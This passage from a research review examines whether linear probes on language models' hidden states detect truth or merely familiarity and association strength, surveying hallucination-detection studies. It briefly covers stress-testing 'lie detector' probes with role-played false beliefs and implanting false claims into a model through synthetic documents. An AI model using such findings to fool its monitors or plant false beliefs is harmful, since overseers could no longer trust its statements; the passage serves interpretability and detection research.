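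A large divergence also does not prove that the model had learned anything about the person. Someone with an Italian name is likely to have a father with an Italian name, and blocking attention to the subject removes this clue, so some associated errors could be guesses from the name alone. The study covers only four relations, short completions and two models that are small by current standards.

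### Why the result points to association more than familiarity

Cheang and colleagues' results are better explained by a probe that reads association strength than by one that reads only familiarity. They sorted errors by how much the answer depended on the subject, which is closer to association than to fame. In the most popular group, a third of the answers are unassociated errors. A probe that read only familiarity would accept these because the person is well known, while one that read association would reject them because nothing ties the answer to the person. The probe did better than page views on unassociated errors, as we would expect if it rejected at least some of them. However, page views are a rough measure of how often someone appeared in the model's training data, and a better measure might close the gap.

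In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) separated exposure from association by controlling the training data. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small models on texts about 10,000 of them. Each person appeared equally often, and the researchers varied only the strength of the link between surnames and attributes. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random.

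The detectors then had to distinguish answers about people from the training set from answers about nonexistent people, whose names Wang and colleagues made by changing the middle names of real entries. As ρ rose, the models more often gave nonexistent people the attribute associated with their surname, and every detector got worse, including linear probes. A detector that registered whether the full name had occurred in training could have succeeded at any value of ρ, so the decline suggests that the probes responded to the association between surname and attribute instead. But the decline could also have occurred because a model can predict most attributes from surnames without memorising individuals, in which case its hidden states may contain less information about which names were in the training set. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues found that stronger links between surnames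 and attributes also made models worse at recalling facts about people they had been trained on.

The researchers found the same trend in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA. They could not control these models' training, so they estimated association from how often names and terms in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. The detectors did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance where it was highest. For example, when asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer had about eight times as much overlap with the term "computer scientist" as the right one, while neither had much overlap with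 her name. The misleading association was with her profession, so a measure of her own fame would not have revealed it.

Fame also poorly explains which errors models make. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as the possible answers. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45 to 57% of the questions they got wrong, depending on the model and settings. The models were therefore less likely to err when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

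### Errors sorted in other ways

If the weakness is real, it should also appear when researchers sort errors by some other rule. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted them by whether the model could be led to the right answer without extra information. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed uncertainty.

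Detectors that use internal states caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues if confabulations are mostly unassociated errors, but the two categories match only roughly. A model that has thoroughly learned a popular myth will repeat it however the question is worded. Kim and colleagues would call this error a confabulation, while Cheang and colleagues would probably call it an associated hallucination. Both groups recommend reporting results separately for each kind of error.

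In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied questions where the model had the knowledge it needed but a competing association led it to the wrong answer. In one example, the model had to say whether a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars was Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training text ties the record label more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart.

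They first checked that Llama-3.1-8B knew the facts needed to answer a set of similar questions about scientists. Three detectors based on internal representations, one of them Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, had AUROCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.73 on these questions, compared with 0.73, 0.84 and 0.87 on TriviaQA. This looks like the same weakness. However, when they added questions about facts the model did not know, the share of errors due to missing knowledge rose from 15% to 43%. If such errors were always easy to detect, the AUROCs should have risen too, but the first stayed at 0.57 and the others fell to 0.66 and 0.65. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the questions themselves, perhaps because they offer two plausible candidates, so that even a guess is not obviously unfounded.

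Tong and colleagues also measured how much more often the model mentioned a given award, school or other attribute when describing one candidate than when describing the other. The difference averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 for those it got right. The associations were about as strong on average for correct answers as for errors, so a detector of association strength alone could hardly tell the two apart.

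Their own detector removes the phrase that most influences the answer and measures how the model's preference changes. Removing a misleading phrase often moves the model towards the right answer, whereas removing the phrase behind a correct answer tends to leave it undecided. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the questions where the model knew the facts, so the model's responses to altered questions contained much information about its errors that the three representation-based detectors had missed.

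## Tests in which familiarity cannot separate true from false

Even when errors are sorted by cause, they and the correct answers are about different people. Researchers can avoid this by using true and false test items about the same subject, so that familiarity with the subject favours neither. Probes often rank such items better than chance, but in most of these tests association strength or some other signal could explain the result.

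### Candidate answers to the same question

The simplest design compares several answers to one question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered every question about 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If a model never produced the dataset's correct answer, the researchers added it to the candidates. For each question, they calculated K, the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher. K is essentially an AUROC within a single question, so the subject's fame cannot affect it.

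One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
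| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of generating an answer ranks three pairs correctly, the model's judgement when asked ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. However, K measures only ranking. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would reject all six answers, including the right ones.

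For every model and relation, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on the model's output. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The training examples also held familiarity constant. Gekhman and colleagues used questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. They point out that the usual method uses whatever answers a model gives, so most right answers come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe trained that way may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer at all. They did not test whether this happens.

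A probe that read only the strength of association, ignoring "married to" or "wrote", would still rank many of these answers correctly. The person most strongly associated with someone is often their spouse, and the person most strongly associated with a book is usually its author. In the bus example, the probe could register only that "Volvo" occurs in both the question and the answer. Outperforming the probability of generating an answer doesn't rule this out, because that probability also depends on how common the words are, and the hidden states may carry a cleaner measure of association.

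The wording of the answers might also have helped the probe. Every right answer in the training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers came from sampling with a lot of randomness, which can produce odd strings. The probe could have learned to favour names in the dataset's style, and the correct answers that the researchers added at test time had that style too. When the probe chose one answer per question, accuracy averaged 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answers. It rose to 32.0% when the candidates included the added answers. Adding wrong answers in the same style would show how much of this increase came from wording.

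Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. They read the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself (such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital), where their probes worked best. On trivia questions, the probe barely helped Mistral-7b-instruct when the model was already mostly right. It raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points in some other groups of questions, including those on which the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Some gain was likely in that group because the model's usual answer there is wrong by definition. But picking at random would find the right answer less than half the time, so the probe must have had some information about which answer was right, or about something correlated with being right.

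Orgad and colleagues trained probes to identify the questions on which a model would keep giving the same wrong answer. The probes reached AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers. If repeated errors usually come from strong associations, these low AUROCs are consistent with the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found on associated errors.

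A better test would use wrong answers that are more strongly associated with the question than the right ones are. TruthfulQA comes close, since many of its wrong answers are popular myths. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used this direction to choose answers to new questions. On TruthfulQA, this method was correct 72 to 81% of the time across five models, compared with 29 to 40% for choosing the most probable answer. But a direction learned from science questions did not work on TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models compared, the directions for the two benchmarks were nearly perpendicular. The TruthfulQA direction may therefore reflect how that benchmark's right answers tend to be worded, for instance as denials of a myth. Armstrong and colleagues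 appear to have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests they now interpret their results much more cautiously.

Holding the prompt constant can expose shortcuts other than familiarity. For example, if only the wrong answers come with a prompt to play a character, a probe can do well by detecting the role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight published probes on 8,916 of the models' answers. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came with the same character prompt.

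### Better calibration as an explanation

Probes often judge answers more accurately than the model's own output does. Some researchers took this as evidence that models "know" more than they express, or even lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the difference may instead come from better calibration. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are right. Probes were well calibrated on three question sets, while the output of GPT-J, a 2021 model, was poorly calibrated on two of them. On those two, accuracy rose from 61.8% with the output to 62.5% with the probe, and from 50.4% to 71.0%. On the third, a set of science questions, it rose from 84.1% to 88.6%.

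If models represented correct answers but output wrong ones, the output should often be confidently wrong where the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these cases in only one question set, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was uncertain. The probe had also been trained on labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When they fine-tuned the smaller GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the question sets and trailed it by 1.7 on the third.

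A probe could be well calibrated through familiarity alone, by giving less extreme scores when the subject is obscure. But this would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. Each science question had one right and one wrong answer, so familiarity with the subject cannot explain the 4.5-point gain on these questions.

The later comparison by Gekhman and colleagues also rules out the simplest version of the calibration argument. Recalibrating a score makes it more or less extreme without changing the order of the answers, so it cannot change K. However, they compared a trained probe with untrained outputs, and fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap.

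Studies that compare answers across questions have since found much smaller benefits from hidden states once the baseline is strong:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions from features of the prompt, such as its domain and a rough category of difficulty. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better overall and 2.5 points worse on obscure subjects, and differences of this size were within the noise.
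- On one of the tasks behind the small gains that Li and colleagues found, the labels depended on whether an identifier existed in a database. For a Qwen model, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe could look excellent on this task without adding anything.
- Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly from hidden states computed on the question alone. In their standard evaluation, the model's own hidden states worked no better than another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

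A probe that sees only the question may therefore mostly measure how hard the question is for language models in general, which depends partly on how well known the subject is. These results do not contradict the within-question results, because a question's difficulty is the same for all its candidate answers.

### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own errors

Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences had the same subjects, but many of the false ones were absurd, such as one about a zebra that flies. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the dataset with falsehoods to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text.

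For each true sentence, they substituted every other value in the dataset and calculated the perplexity of each result. They dropped the fact if the true sentence was not in the tenth with the lowest perplexity, reasoning that the model probably did not know it. Otherwise, they drew a false sentence from the ones with less than 1.1 times the true sentence's perplexity. The table gives the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA2-7b at layer 16, always tested on a topic it was not trained on.

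| Topic | Trained and tested on random falsehoods | Trained on random, tested on plausible | Trained and tested on plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points on average, but it barely changed for cities and fell by about 20 points for animals, where the new set had only 116 sentences. The false sentences in the new set were often more fluent than the true ones, so fluency can't explain the 74%. A classifier trained on the random falsehoods would have learned, if anything, that fluent sentences are true.

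The test again does not control for association strength. Servedio and colleagues noticed that models gave some values a low perplexity whatever the subject. So a sentence that places a small city in a large, often-mentioned country could be as fluent as the true one, even if the model had learned no link between the city and the country. The classifier could reject the sentence because that link is missing.

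In a second test, they asked the model each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. Each question then contributed roughly equal numbers of the model's right and wrong answers, so the fame of its subject could not predict the label. Classifiers trained and tested on these answers averaged at most 59% accuracy for LLaMA2-7b and 58% for OPT-6.7b, where guessing would give about 50%. Adjusting the threshold did not help.

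This seems to conflict with the success of Orgad and colleagues' probe, which also helped on questions where right and wrong answers were about equally common. But both results could hold, because a probe can rank answers well within each question and still classify them badly across questions. Suppose it scores the right answer 0.8 and the wrong answer 0.6 on one question, and 0.4 and 0.2 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 labels only two of the four answers correctly, and no threshold labels more than three correctly. Servedio and colleagues also read the hidden state at the last token of the sentence. For Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues found that moving the probe from the last generated token to the answer itself raised its AUROC on trivia from 0.71 to 0.85. The 59% may therefore understate what the hidden states contain, although the two studies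 used different models.

### Negation

Negating a sentence reverses its truth but leaves most of its words unchanged. "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba" is false, although Oranjestad and Aruba are strongly associated. "Oranjestad is not a city in Japan" is true, although Oranjestad and Japan are only weakly associated. Association and truth therefore favor opposite answers in negated sentences, much as familiarity and recollection did in Jacoby's exclusion test. Rewordings that preserve the meaning, such as typos, translation or reordering, don't create this conflict.

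Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a truth signal (+T for true statements, −T for false ones) and an association signal (+A for strong associations, −A for weak ones). Without negation, true statements score T + A and false ones −T − A, a difference of 2(T + A). With negation, they score T − A and −T + A, a difference of 2(T − A). If the probe reads only association, its ranking reverses, and an AUROC of 0.9 on ordinary statements becomes about 0.1 on negated ones. If it reads only truth, the AUROC stays at 0.9. For a mixture, the AUROC on negated statements is above 0.5 if T is larger than A and below 0.5 if A is larger.

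Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reported that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's fail to generalise across negation, and attributed this to the probing methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure depends more on the language model. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

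| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference, which supports Bao and colleagues. The failures in Llama-2-7B matter for the earlier evidence because Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did best in that model. A probe can evidently do well on ordinary statements in a model where its direction does not generalize to negated ones.

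For the 70B models, the results are good evidence that the probes don't read only association, because a probe that did would score below 0.5. Association could still have some influence, since a probe that weighted truth slightly more than association would also succeed. Fluency could also explain the results if larger models assign lower probability to false negations than to true ones. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so if the trend with capability continues, current models should do even better.

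Bao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that joined two statements with "and" or "or", and the probes again ranked true sentences above false ones more often than chance. This is weaker evidence because true compound sentences contain more true parts on average than false ones, so a probe that averaged the association strengths of the two parts would also succeed.

### From invented names to wrong mathematics

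If a probe detects only whether a name is familiar to the model, it should not be able to tell correct mathematical solutions from incorrect ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. A language model with web search labelled the training examples, and the probe scored each token as the model being probed generated it. They then tested the probes on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and gave each solution the score of the token rated most likely to be hallucinated.

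| Detector, AUROC on MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Recognising names cannot explain these results, so the probes must also detect something more general, possibly uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. It doesn't use hidden states, yet it did as well as the probe for the smaller model. Broader familiarity could also contribute, because a model is more likely to solve problems that resemble those in its training data. The probes were also trained on trivia answers labelled right or wrong, which may have taught them a more general signal than invented names would have.

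Taking the highest token score could also give longer solutions higher scores. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a high score whether or not the solution was right, a 200-token solution would have an 18% chance of containing at least one high-scoring token, and a 600-token solution would have a 45% chance. Wrong solutions may well be longer, because harder problems need more steps. Comparing right and wrong solutions of the same length would remove this effect.

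Other probes have transferred less well to mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction failed there, but it used only the question, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probe used the whole solution. Across ten datasets, Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of task rarely did better on another than the model's output probabilities. They concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness for different skills.

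Obeso and colleagues also applied each model's probe to text written by other models, using versions of the probes that slightly modified the model reading the text. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the model's own text. The probes therefore depend only on what the reading model computes from the text, not on the state of the model that made the error. Larger models made better detectors, which would be expected if the probes used the reading model's knowledge, but larger models may also have better-learned associations.

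The researchers acknowledge that their method does not suit errors that wrongly connect two real things, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", because these contain no invented name to detect.

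## Whether probe scores follow how often something was seen in training

If a probe measures familiarity, its scores should rise with the amount of training text about a subject, even among real subjects. Researchers have tested this in models that were already trained, where they usually have to estimate that amount from popularity or word counts, and in models where they controlled it.

### Popularity in twelve models

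Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, followed up the earlier comparison of famous and invented names with a dataset that also covers less famous real names. It contains 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented names. Brzezinka divided the real entries in each domain into ten equal bands by a year of page views on Polish Wikipedia, and chose invented names with about as many tokens as the real ones. Brzezinka then asked twelve models a short question in Polish about who or what each entry was. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names, using the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

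This is a familiarity probe, not a truthfulness probe, because its labels don't depend on whether any answer is right. It can still show whether hidden states reflect how often the model saw something in training, which a truthfulness probe might pick up. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the probe's score and page views among the real entries (1 means both rank the entries identically).

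| Model family | Training on Polish | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | built for Polish | 1.5 to 11 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | existing models trained further on Polish text | 4 to 12 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | multilingual | 4 and 12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | multilingual | 1.7 to 14 | about 0 to 0.11 |

Training on Polish mattered more than size. Two of the PLLuM models are Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B trained further on Polish, so Brzezinka could compare them with the originals. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for the Llama model and from 0.10 to 0.28 for the Mistral model.

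Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may still have a familiarity signal despite their low correlations. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real entries from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86, though some of this may come from what the names look like, because a classifier that saw only their letters reached 0.79. A likelier explanation for the low correlations is that page views on Polish Wikipedia reflect what Polish readers look up, which may have little to do with how often a name appears in mostly non-Polish training text. If so, the rise after Polish training is what we would expect from a signal that follows exposure. Some of the correlation arises because the probe's positive examples were all popular, but this was true for all twelve models and cannot explain the differences between them.

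Brzezinka also tested whether the score predicts wrong answers. Four models each answered questions about 240 of the real entries five times, and another language model graded the answers. Bielik-11B was right 6% of the time in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular. The familiarity score predicted which entries Bielik-11B would mostly get wrong with an AUROC of 0.76, although the probe was not trained on any answers. Adding the score to a statistical model that already contained page views and domain improved the prediction for Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and for Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). The Qwen3 result is shaky, because that model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 entries. Brzezinka also writes that the probe beats page views at choosing which questions Bielik-11B should answer, but the figures appear to favour page views, which scored 0.606 against the probe's 0.662 on a measure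 where lower is better.

### Why controlling for page views is not enough

The probe's score therefore contains information about errors that page views do not. This information may reflect knowledge or exposure that page views fail to measure.

Suppose that exposure is the only thing that links a probe's score to the correctness of an answer. Let a be the correlation between exposure and the score, b the correlation between exposure and correctness, and r the correlation between exposure and page views. The score and correctness then have a correlation of ab. After controlling for page views, what remains is

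ab(1 − r²) / √((1 − a²r²)(1 − b²r²))

If page views measured exposure perfectly, r would be 1 and controlling for page views would reduce the correlation to zero. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the correlation before any control is 0.35. Controlling for page views lowers it only to 0.19 if r is 0.76, and to 0.31 if r is 0.41. A probe that read only exposure would therefore still appear to read out some knowledge that popularity does not explain.

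These values of r are realistic. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The correlation between these counts and page views averaged 0.76 across the five types. It was only 0.41 among the most common entities and 0.10 among the rarest, and it was zero among the rarest people. The overall figure is somewhat inflated because the sample included only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type.

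The models' own judgements followed exposure more closely than page views did. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked OLMo-3.1-32B which of two entities was more popular and used its choices to rank the entities. The ranking's correlation with the counts was 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the rarest entities. If a model's answers can contain more information about its exposure than page views do, its hidden states probably can too. The formula predicts a misleading remainder in this situation.

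Other estimates of r vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.81 for 525 concepts in the Pile, an older public training corpus, while *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports 0.35 between page views and how often names appear in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Part of the gap may come from the choice of items. The 525 concepts range from about 50 occurrences to more than 900,000, and items that differ so much are easier to rank. Page views also record what people look up now, which can change after a model's training ends.

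Counting how often a name occurs in the training text is better, but one person can have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got a footballer's sport wrong when the question used the title of his Wikipedia article, but right when it used his nickname. Accuracy depended both on how often the particular name occurred in training and on how often the person occurred under any name. A probe could respond to either count, and a single popularity figure per person doesn't separate them. *LMEnt* (2025) helps by providing a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with labels for about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities,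 so researchers can count an entity's mentions across its different names. The corpus is tiny by current standards, so it suits experiments on small models.

### Counting pairs instead of names

Researchers can also use open corpora to separate familiarity from association strength, by counting how often a subject appears at all and how often it appears with the answer. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* for about two dozen relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive.

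They were interested in whether a model represents a relation in a simple, linear way. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they took the hidden state s at the subject (Miles Davis) in a middle layer, and the final hidden state o from which the model predicts the answer (trumpet). They then used eight examples to estimate a matrix W and a vector b such that

o ≈ Ws + b

If this approximation captures what the model computes, it should also be possible to use it to edit the hidden state at "Miles Davis" so that the model answers "guitar". The paper mainly judges the approximation's quality by the share of such edits that succeed.

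In the OLMo models, this measure correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) appeared. Almost all edits succeeded once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Checkpoints from different stages of training were available for the OLMo models, and it did not matter at which stage the pairs reached this frequency. Linear structure therefore follows association more closely than familiarity, at least when we compare whole relations. We can't tell from these averages whether the same holds for individual facts within a relation.

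Merullo and colleagues' results make any correlation between a linear probe's scores and frequency harder to interpret, although they did not test truthfulness probes. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in training. Yet only 44% of the edits worked for this relation. The model could evidently retrieve many rare facts without representing them in the simple form that common facts take. A linear probe might miss such knowledge. Its scores would then be lower for rare facts even if it detected knowledge wherever it could, so a correlation with frequency does not by itself show that a probe detects familiarity.

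They also fitted a regression on these measures to OLMo-7B and used it to estimate how often answers such as "The Beatles" had appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy. Neither regression was good at estimating how often a subject and an answer had appeared together. A model's internal computations can therefore carry more information about the frequency of a single term than its output does, which makes frequency a plausible shortcut for a probe.

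Frequency alone is nevertheless a poor detector of errors. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often the words of questions and answers appeared in training text and compared the counts with whether a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly. For general knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's words gave an AUROC of about 0.6, and the probability the model assigned to its answer did consistently better. Very frequent answers were often wrong, perhaps because models guess common answers when they have learned little about a subject.

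### When fame helps and association misleads

Models did not tend to choose famous wrong answers on the scientist pairs in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They should have if familiarity caused most errors. Each question describes a career that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. GPT-5.2, with its higher reasoning setting, was wrong on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous, and on 13.5% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, the figures were 17.4% and 34.2%.

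The design of the questions may explain this. The deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, so a model has to know something about that person, and models know more about famous people. In the example, the description excludes whoever formulated special relativity, and almost any model can connect that with Einstein. More exposure to the wrong candidate then helps because the model knows more about that person. The result counts against a simple preference for famous names, but not against the idea that exposure matters.

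A detector based only on which scientist is more famous would accept an answer if the model chose the more famous one and reject it otherwise. From the error rates above, and ignoring ties, it would accept 37% of GPT-5.2's correct answers and 49% of its wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.44. This is worse than chance partly because the wrong scientist is the more famous one in 61% of the questions. If that share were half, the same error rates would give 0.55. Claude's error rates give almost identical results, 0.44 and 0.55. Fame is a weak predictor of these errors in either case, so these questions would be a good test for a probe suspected of reading fame.

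Missing knowledge does not explain most of the errors either. For each pair, the models also answered two separate questions about the facts that the choice depended on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. For every model, at most 5.5% of the errors occurred where both separate answers were wrong.

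Tong and colleagues attribute such errors to competing associations. They measured the effect of blanking out individual phrases and found that 19% of phrase pairs pushed towards opposite answers in questions the model got wrong, compared with 14% in questions it got right. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, and it cannot show where the associations came from.

They therefore set the exposure themselves, using 50 invented pairs of people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in one. They then trained three existing models further on texts about these people, updating only the last four layers. In these texts, one shared fact appeared more often with the first person and another more often with the second. As this imbalance grew from none to its maximum, mentioning a shared fact increasingly pushed the model towards the person it had appeared with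 more often. The effect, measured in log-probability, rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in a Qwen2.5 model, from 0.002 to 0.06 in a Llama-3.2 model and from 0.01 to 0.56 in a Ministral-3 model.

This is direct evidence that the frequency of an association changes a model's answers even when the fact is equally true of both people. The same setup would also be a good way to test a truthfulness probe, though Tong and colleagues did not do so. If the probe's score for a shared fact rose with the imbalance, the probe would be measuring association strength, because the truth of the fact never changes.

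### Recognition and recall after a few exposures

An older experiment, Orhan's *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), controlled exposure more simply. It adapted tests of human memory to 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, all now long outdated. Orhan trained each model one, two or three times on 600 sentences from blog posts written after its original training data, then gave it two kinds of test.

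In the recognition test, each studied sentence came with a lure, and the model succeeded if it assigned a higher probability to the studied one. After a single exposure, almost all the models were highly accurate, even when the lure differed only in one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". In the recall test, the model had to complete a studied sentence from its first half. No model had near-perfect recall after one exposure, but most did after three. Orhan then continued training one model on news articles. Its recall of the original sentences fell sharply within about ten updates, while its recognition of them fell much less.

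At some levels of exposure, then, a model can recognise a sentence it cannot reproduce. A single memory strength with two thresholds could produce this result, as it could for remember and know answers. To recognise a sentence, the model only has to assign it a slightly higher probability than the lure, but to recall it, each of its tokens has to be the model's most probable next token.

Orhan also found that after one pass through some sequences of random words, the models assigned them higher probabilities than they assigned to normal sentences they had not seen. Fluency, as measured by these probabilities, therefore partly reflects familiarity with the exact wording, so a probe that uses fluency may also be using familiarity.

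Whereas Orhan measured probabilities, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) examined hidden states in *Fresh in memory*. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings, so that the model's earlier training could not help, and divided the people into six groups. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about one group after another. A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data.

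The direction that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found mainly reflected how recently the model had trained on a person. Training on an old group again moved that group to the recent end. A group also moved further along the direction when the model went through it 15 times instead of 5. The groups also fell in training order along a direction that separated people the model had trained on from people it hadn't. Differences in the length of the hidden states or in the model's confidence did not fully explain these results. When the researchers trained the model another 30 times on all the groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance.

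So hidden states can contain a linear record of exposure that is unrelated to truth. The probes in this experiment learned to detect it because their labels were the stages of the model's training. A truthfulness probe would use the same record only if the true statements in its training set tended to concern things that had appeared more often or more recently in the model's training data.

### Probes on implanted falsehoods

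Researchers can also train a model on something false and then test the model with a truthfulness probe. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with synthetic document finetuning. For each false claim, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. The researchers then trained the target model on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They mostly implanted one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B.

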